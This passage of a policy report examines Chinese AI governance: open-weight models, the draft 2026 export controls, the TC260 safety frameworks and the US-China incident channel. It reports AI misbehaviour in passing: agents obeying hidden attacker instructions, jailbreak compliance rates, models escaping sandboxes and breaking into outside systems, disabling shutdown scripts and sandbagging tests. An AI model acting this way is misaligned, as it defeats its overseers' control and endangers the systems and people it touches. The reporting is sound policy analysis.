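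Running the model at home does not remove the political adjustments. A 2025 evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, criticised DeepSeek's models for censorship and poor security. The models repeated misleading Chinese official narratives four times as often as the American models tested. NIST also tested whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email, would obey hidden instructions from an attacker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to obey as those built on American models, and in the simulations some of them sent out users' passwords.

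The US government was not a neutral judge. In the agency's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", and the US AI Action Plan had ordered officials to look for Chinese propaganda in Chinese models. But the results are specific, and anyone can check them by downloading the models and repeating the tests. The tests covered models from 2025, and Moonshot's and DeepSeek's current ones may do better or worse.

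In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test in which it asked DeepSeek's R1 to write computer code and varied the description of the customer. The code had serious flaws in 19 per cent of cases when the request contained nothing political, and in 27 per cent when the customer was an industrial site in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had planned this. It suspected that training the model to avoid some subjects had also made it worse at tasks related to them. Buyers could easily miss such a fault, since few would think to mention Tibet when testing a programming assistant.

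The evidence justifies caution more than a ban. A capable user can run a Chinese model locally, test it for hidden faults and retrain it where it evades questions. But the governments that Beijing most wants to help have the fewest people able to do that work, so they are more likely to use the model as it comes, with its censorship intact.

### Who pays for free models

Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, thinks the main danger to China's strategy is commercial. In the CEIAS collection she argues that Chinese companies are making open-weight systems the world's default but undermining their own ability to charge for them. For example, if Moonshot had to charge $10 per million tokens to cover the costs of training and running a model, a hosting company in Frankfurt that had downloaded the weights could charge $6 and still make money, because it paid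 nothing for the training. Moonshot would then have to match that price and lose what it spent on training.

Competition among Chinese companies makes this worse. García Herrero calls it *neijuan*, or "involution", a contest in which everyone works harder for less. The reports from Shanghai support her account of the domestic market. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay for AI video but that text and general assistants bring in little, so developers increasingly depend on sales abroad. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis describe a fear that open models will make building models unprofitable everywhere, including for Anthropic and OpenAI.

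Moonshot's sales are the best argument against her. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in two months to a billion dollars, which is respectable for a company that gives its product away. But those sales don't show that Moonshot makes a profit, and it has protected them by limiting how open it is. It sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, and its licence for K3 is aimed at competitors like the one in the Frankfurt example. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and people in the industry told Graylin and his colleagues that this was a business decision.

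Her argument is relevant to the willingness to bear costs as well as to capacity. So far Chinese companies and their investors have paid for the free models, while the Chinese government has collected much of the diplomatic credit. A leader in Kindleberger's sense keeps supplying the world even when doing so is expensive, and a start-up preparing to sell its shares cannot promise that. The state could pay instead. It now owns part of DeepSeek, which has no ordinary business model and which investors value partly because they expect the government to support it. But Chinese companies that plan to expand abroad often resist state investment because foreign customers distrust it.

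### The draft export controls of October 2026

Other governments can build on Chinese models with confidence only if they expect the supply to continue. They had reason to doubt this in July 2026, when Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to Chatham House, the talks reportedly covered whether foreigners should be able to download the weights at all. Yet in Shanghai that same month, leaders of Chinese AI companies said that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Either they did not know, or officials disagreed, or the plan was narrower than the reports suggested.

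The narrower reading now looks right. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Exporters could not sell prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and alters malicious software, and the core technology of models trained on data the state considers most sensitive. The draft also covers methods for designing stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

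Rong (2026), in the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives three thresholds for ordinary large models. A model's core technology becomes restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but ranks in the top ten. The thresholds therefore cover every Chinese model that a foreign government would regard as frontier AI.

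The next step depends on how the technology leaves China. The table follows the ministry's explanation, which Xie and Huang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How restricted AI technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use weights or papers that are already public | No control |
| They use the model through a website, an app or a paid connection | No control |
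| The developer publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs an unpublished model on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The controls would apply mainly to private transfers, such as the sale of a company or of its unpublished technology. Rong traces them to the case of Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal. Officials evidently wanted a rule that would block such sales in advance.

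The draft also resembles a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule controlled exports of closed model weights above the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and it also exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it four months later. China had spent years condemning American technology controls, and its own draft weakens that complaint. But the draft leaves foreigners access to nearly everything they now use, whereas American chip controls keep other countries from buying chips they badly want.

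The draft's licence requirement matters more than its exemptions suggest. Weights that are already public are free of control, but each new release would need a licence, even if the commerce ministry promises to grant it at once. Before October a developer could publish a model whenever it liked. If the draft becomes law, an official will have to approve each release and could start refusing without any new legislation. The ministry also intends to adjust the list as technology develops. Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register before exporting any listed technology, and this duty lasts until the final list takes effect.

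Moonshot provided an early test on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared, when it published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The model was China's best and, at 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the draft's size limit. Beijing had an obvious opportunity to keep its strongest model at home, but it let the release go ahead. One case can't settle the matter, but it is stronger evidence than the July reports.

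A government that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it if Beijing changes its policy, because Beijing cannot take the weights back. Users of closed American models have no such protection. Blablová points out in the CEIAS collection that Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. If China stopped releasing new models, however, a country that relied on K3.1 Pro would have a working system that fell further and further behind the frontier. That would be tolerable for years in a court's translation service, but it might not be for long in a system defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

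The draft also contains the first commercial advantage of joining WAICO. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, shared technology and common rules. If this means faster licences for unpublished models, members could get them sooner than non-members such as Thailand or Nigeria. Beijing could then grant this benefit to one government and withhold it from another, as Washington does with chips. Members would not know how far to trust Beijing until one of them had voted against China in the Council and then applied for a licence.

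## How China treats frontier risk at home

Other governments are more likely to accept Chinese rules on severe AI risks if Chinese companies already follow them. China regulates AI heavily through registration, pre-release tests and penalties, but most of its binding rules concern content. Official bodies have published increasingly detailed advice on frontier risk since 2024, and in late 2026 several leading developers began to act on parts of it. But no published Chinese rule clearly obliges a company to hold back a model because it could help someone make a weapon.

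### What the binding rules cover

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. The standard that requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data also sets tests for the model's answers. The company writes at least 2,000 questions and draws 1,000 of them, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90 per cent. The model must also decline at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions. It may decline no more than 5 per cent of a third list, made up of questions it should answer, so that developers cannot pass by making it refuse almost everything.

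The standard names 31 risks, including discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and incitement to subversion. Its 2024 version also urged developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these dangers.

The CAC enforces labelling rules that took effect in September 2025. It has penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (Geopolitechs, 2026) describes earlier Chinese regulation as mainly about model registration, content moderation and data.

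China can evidently make companies test a model against a pass mark before release. Regulators could add questions about pathogens to the existing test, though they would need specialists to write and grade them. Even then, a model that gives harmless answers may still do harm when it acts as an agent. The rules also apply only to services for the public in China, so a company that only published weights for foreigners to download would largely fall outside them.

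The rules also shape what companies worry about. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that a developer's most immediate constraint is the risk of breaking rules on politically sensitive content and losing future business. After visiting the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules a burden. Several people there said that American chip controls make this worse, because a company short of compute will test its models less thoroughly. This is plausible, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

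China may pass a broader AI law. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. Reports of the plan include no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

### Three frameworks in three years

Chinese officials deal with frontier risk mainly through guidance. The most important document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's direction.

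| Document | Legal force | What it adds on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| First framework, September 2024 | Guidance | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| Second framework, September 2025 | Guidance | Weapons knowledge, misuse of open models, emergency shutdown |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents; users keep the final decision |
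| Third framework, September 2026 | Guidance | Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown; AI that improves itself; cyberattacks that agents start on their own |

The second framework proposed specific remedies for some of these dangers. AI models learn some weapons science from ordinary training data and can find more with search tools. The framework warned that extremists could use such systems "to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (China Daily, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. For loss of control, the framework suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to stop a system in an extreme situation. Its proposals for open models were much weaker. It warned that criminals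 could turn them into malicious models, but offered little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

The earlier frameworks treated loss of control as a future possibility. In a boxed passage, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether its pace and direction will exceed what people can predict and control. American safety researchers have raised many of the same concerns.

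The third framework is still only guidance. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says it is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. Guidance from the CAC probably has more influence than similar advice would in a country with weaker regulators. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing into new binding laws.

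Guidance can also turn into standards quickly. Within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second framework appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Under this scheme, an agent that controls a city's power supply would rank well above a chatbot that recommends restaurants. That is sensible, but a developer could not tell from the grade alone how much help with a pathogen is too much.

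Frontier risk also competes with many other concerns. The second framework covers nearly thirty risks. The third gives first priority to promoting AI innovation, and lists foreign export controls as a threat to AI supply chains and illegal output as a security problem. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it is unlikely to happen soon. Lee notes that Beijing wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who have to meet those targets have little reason to slow a release.

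### An association of institutes and a laboratory that tests

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, according to the Longterm Wiki. Its founders were established institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. CnAISDA is a network whose members do most of the work, though it presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to a state AI safety institute. Britain's institute, by contrast, is part of the government and has its own staff and budget, and some companies give it models to test before release.

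The association has mainly held meetings and gathered promises. At the 2025 Shanghai conference it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, Concordia AI reported. It also took over a set of safety commitments that an industry alliance had coordinated and 17 Chinese companies had signed, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risk but did not include DeepSeek. It also found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the separate commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

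Member institutions do the serious testing, above all the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets two limits for each danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs closer attention, and one that crosses a red line poses an unacceptable risk. The laboratory tested leading models from several countries and found none over a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. It also runs OpenCompass, which compares models on hundreds of benchmarks.

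Graylin's co-author Paul Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, partly because it trains large models itself. That also means it would be testing its competitors' models. He sees little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to submit a model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. If the laboratory found that a finished Alibaba model had crossed the red line for biological risk, it could publish the result but might have no way to make anyone act on it.

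Other parts of the network are growing. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform on which Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers around the world for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Thorbecke reports that another Shanghai laboratory, with ties to Fudan University, tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of loss of control. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

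The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a standards group on AI safety. At its first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring international recognition of test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). One of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry's involvement could give the group's standards more force, but it may also return the group's focus to the kinds of security the police already handle.

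### What developers test and publish

Until recently, Chinese developers published very little about severe risks. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for these risks but did not share the results. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, in which developers provided safety reports for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Her column does not break the figure down by country.

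Several companies changed their approach in autumn 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its model Hy4, describing the model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke says Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent (2026) had promised to release the card with the model's weights. Chang reports that the company also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce misuse (*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, 2026). DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.

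These steps are voluntary, and each company decides what to test. They are still a real change, because outsiders can criticise a published card and ask competitors why they have none.

Independent ratings from before this change put Chinese developers near the bottom. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D-. The institute gives credit for published policies and test results, so a company that tests in private will score badly.

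Jailbreak studies measure the models more directly. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, an American networking company, used an automated attack to try 50 harmful requests on several models. DeepSeek R1 complied with all of them, and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26 per cent. But Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 complied with 96 per cent, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o with 86 per cent. NIST found a wider gap in its 2025 evaluation. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

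The Cisco results suggest that the effort a developer puts into safety training matters more than its nationality. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and Chinese developers may have caught up since. More recent evidence is mixed. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or sealed-off computer environment, in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. American models have also bypassed sandboxes.

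China is clearly behind the best American developers on disclosure and outside testing, but American practice is uneven, and China is less clearly behind the United States on law. No federal law requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, though California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. In the CEIAS collection, Blablová mentions federal reviews of frontier models before release, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating in June how Anthropic should release its strongest models. President Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed. Yet OpenAI's agents escaped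 in July and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it gives up most of the safeguards that a closed developer has after release, such as suspending accounts or changing the model. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. TC260 acknowledges in its third framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no update will repair every copy.

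Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release should protect against misuse for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Tencent moved towards this with Hy4, and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke. These changes make the models less appealing to customers who want those skills for defence.

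Hacking probably draws so heavily on ordinary programming that a developer can't remove much of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming. An attacker needs to read unfamiliar code, notice mistakes and keep working through a long task, and programmers pay Moonshot for the same skills. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to remove, because few customers need a model that knows how to make a pathogen spread more easily.

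Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages. A staged release can give trusted users time to find problems and repair their own systems, but after the last stage the weights are fully public. Alibaba has taken the surest precaution by keeping its more powerful model closed, though it may have done so mainly for business reasons.

Supporters of open release say that defenders need these models too, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a good example. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the attack after more restricted American models proved less useful. One had rejected the requests because they looked like hacking. Defenders who have a model's weights can use it without first convincing anyone that their intentions are good.

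This argument is convincing for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by several months, which gives software companies some time to use the stronger closed models for this work. However, a hospital with old computers and no security staff may not install the repairs for years. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a disease, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a model takes to download.

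The other argument for openness is that it spreads power. If only a few American companies had the most capable systems, they and their government could decide who may use them. This worries Beijing. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. Smaller countries have even less protection against such a concentration of power. CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models also concentrates power, because it creates dependence and spreads security flaws and the Communist Party's ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". But users can retrain or replace an open model, so this dependence is easier to escape than dependence on a closed one.

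Neither argument requires a developer to publish every model. China could allow open release by default and make an exception when a model exceeds a set limit in a test for biological weapons capability or uncontrolled self-copying. Officials could ask for such a test when a developer applies for the licence in the draft export controls, though the draft aims to keep technology in China rather than to make it safe. In the television interview, the presenter says the third framework sets red lines for downloading and using open models. Those might restrain a company in Hangzhou, but anyone abroad who already has the weights can ignore them.

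### Whose control?

Xi Jinping told the 2026 Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control", and two months later the same demand appeared in TC260's third framework. The phrase could mean that AI systems must not escape their operators' control, or that the party and the state must supervise those operators. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the ambiguity because it can mean either safety or security.

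Chatham House takes the political reading, arguing that human control in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the CAC. Lee asks "whose control?" and points to an essay by Chen, the security minister, on six categories of AI risk. Chen put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and tighter management of data and online information. The binding rules also fit this reading, since they require tests of a chatbot's political answers but not of its knowledge of pathogens.

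Yet the passages on loss of control do not seem to be only about the party. A model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem for any operator, whatever their politics. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) that the second framework aims to avoid uncontrollable risks to "human survival and development". At the Shanghai conference, Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

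The documents therefore support the technical meaning when they discuss how a system behaves, and assume the political one when they discuss who should govern it. Sheehan and Singer connect the two when they write of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A ruling party that tolerates no rival power has its own strong reason to fear a machine that ignores orders. It matters little to other countries whether Beijing guards against that danger for humanity's sake or its own.

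In other cases, an AI system can be under control in one sense but not the other. A chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen killings accurately is under its operator's control but breaks party rules. A system that helps a security service track dissidents is under both kinds of control and still does harm. Neither meaning clearly limits the armed forces. Lee finds little evidence that anyone argues for restraint in the Chinese military's public doctrine, and the military made adopting AI a formal aim in 2019.

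Another country could adopt the technical parts of China's approach without its rules on political speech. An Indonesian regulator, for example, could require an emergency stop for agents that run public services and use the Shanghai laboratory's tests. But it would have to work out enforcement for itself, because no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have stopped a model over a weapons or loss-of-control risk.

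## What China has agreed with other states on frontier risk

China has put few firm limits on its own developers, but it could still accept some in agreements with other governments. It has signed several international statements on AI safety since 2023. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up an incident channel, through which the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither the statements nor the channel agreement restricts what a Chinese laboratory may build or release.

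### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Outside the United Nations, governments have mainly discussed frontier risk at a series of AI summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI scientist. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments backed testing such models before release. China was not in that session, so its absence from the group does not mean it refused to join.

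| Summit | Main subject of the joint text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Working out thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI and its uses | Signed | Signed |

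The Seoul statement was the most demanding. Its signatories agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon or to evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Its reasons are unclear, and it may have objected more to a process run by American allies than to the thresholds. Still, it signed the three general texts but not this one, which might have led to a safety standard for its own models.

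Status also seems to have mattered to Beijing. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed they were invited to Bletchley at the last minute, whereas the Paris invitation came early and was addressed to the country's leader. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris. The summits had moved away from safety by then, so China was most involved when frontier risk received the least attention.

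Other governments also kept China out of some technical work. In 2024 Beijing wanted to join the American-convened network of AI safety institutes, but foreign contacts said it would need its own institute to be considered. Chinese ministries competed to run one before settling on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The network held its first meeting in November 2024 without China.

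That same month, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting, so anyone can quote it to either of them, which is not true of some later pledges. The statement has no means of verification, and it probably required little concession, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also does not cover AI that only advises the people deciding, such as software that judges whether a radar signal is a missile.

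China has been less willing to sign detailed texts on other military uses of AI. It supported a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse a longer blueprint in Seoul the next year. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, the United States joined China in declining to sign.

### Talks through the trade negotiators

American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. The two governments announced a new AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the new channels.

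China's foreign ministry led its delegation in 2024. This time the talks were led by economic negotiators, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. He Lifeng has much better access to Xi than a foreign ministry department does. But AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs, soybeans and chip controls, so either government can withhold cooperation on it to win concessions on other issues.

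The first dialogue took place around 20 September in New York, during a round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. The only concrete proposal known from the dialogue came from the United States, which, according to Bessent, suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

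### The laboratories at the Security Council

On 23 September, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally create a global alert system.

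The first stage would be easy because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since the 1970s, regardless of how they are made. But the convention has never had inspectors, and the second stage would face the same difficulty with verification, because a government would have to let foreigners learn something about what its laboratories' AI models can do. The United States and China have skipped verification and started with a version of the third stage that covers only the two of them.

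OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He added that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. If so, competition constrains companies less than they often claim, and governments could reasonably ask them to slow down together.

Pakistan, which had signed the WAICO Agreement in July, raised the main objection. Its foreign minister agreed that preserving human judgement and control was the top priority, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few closed models over open ones. Pakistan has its own reasons to worry about being denied technology, since it never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers have restricted its access to nuclear technology for decades.

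Pakistan's warning is a good reason to bargain over access, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous model untested. If every developer had to pass tests that cost several million dollars, Anthropic could easily pay, but a university in Lahore that had adapted an open model could not. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the Council that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. A safety rule could avoid this effect if richer states paid for the tests, or if the rule applied only to the few developers that train models at the frontier. The nuclear treaty offers a precedent, because it combines inspections with a right to peaceful technology.

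China's position that week was similar to Pakistan's but vaguer on safety. Standing beside Trump on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg points out that speakers had told the Council almost the same thing the day before. But Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, had asked for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". A developer can only meet that standard by showing evidence to someone else, and Xi did not mention evidence.

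### The Washington agreement

Trump's statements that week were much more hostile to rules. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He also claimed that China took the same view. Xi's remarks a few hours later were quite different in tone, but they included no proposal that would have disproved Trump's claim.

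The summit nevertheless produced an agreement, which the two governments published in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans called the subject SI and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese called it AI and promised the exchange "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

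American officials quickly set limits on what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Washington can consistently oppose common rules made by many states while talking to China, its one serious rival, about accidents.

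China wants wider participation, at least in principle. On 16 November a reporter asked its foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles. Beijing has not objected to the bilateral channel, although it is also fairly exclusive.

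### What an incident channel needs

Suppose engineers at a Chinese company notice one Sunday night that an AI agent has escaped from a test, rented servers in Virginia and begun to break into an American electricity supplier. The company first has to tell its own government, where an official must decide whether the event is serious enough to report. The official then has to reach someone in Washington who is available, understands the message and has the authority to act. The message has to identify the model, the servers and, if possible, a way to stop the agent. The Americans then need to shut down the servers without mistaking the break-in for an attack by the Chinese state.

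What the channel covers depends on the threshold for reporting, which neither government has published. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a sealed test environment in Britain. Neither incident would qualify if the channel covers only threats to American or Chinese national security, but both would if it covers any loss of control. Australia and Britain might then reasonably ask why they are not part of it.

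EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would answer the line. Sheehan considers China's internet regulator, the CAC, the best counterpart on testing models, but says it has little experience with foreign officials on technical matters. More generally, he says, the Chinese officials who deal well with Americans often have little power, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or interest in them. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel for the United States but does not handle AI emergencies.

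The duties that follow an alert could include a deadline for the first message, a list of facts to share, a promise to answer and a promise not to retaliate while the facts are in doubt. The promise to answer matters because China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

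Such details took more than two decades to work out during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed on a list of nuclear accidents that each would report at once in 1971, and agreed to open permanently staffed centres for routine notifications in 1987. Neither government is known to have announced that the AI channel is working, so it is unclear whether the channel has reached the first of these steps.

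Governments also have reasons to stay silent. A state that reports an incident admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and its rival could use the admission to justify new export controls or frighten away customers. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel cannot rest on verbal promises. It wants the two sides to agree on which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.

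Companies would also have to report incidents to their governments, because governments can only share what they know about. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, but no federal law does. China has rules on reporting serious cyber incidents, but they might not cover a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test.

So far the two governments have agreed only that there should be a channel for serious incidents. A channel is still worth having without an agreed procedure, because officials in a crisis would at least know what number to call.

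### Two accounts of Shenzhen

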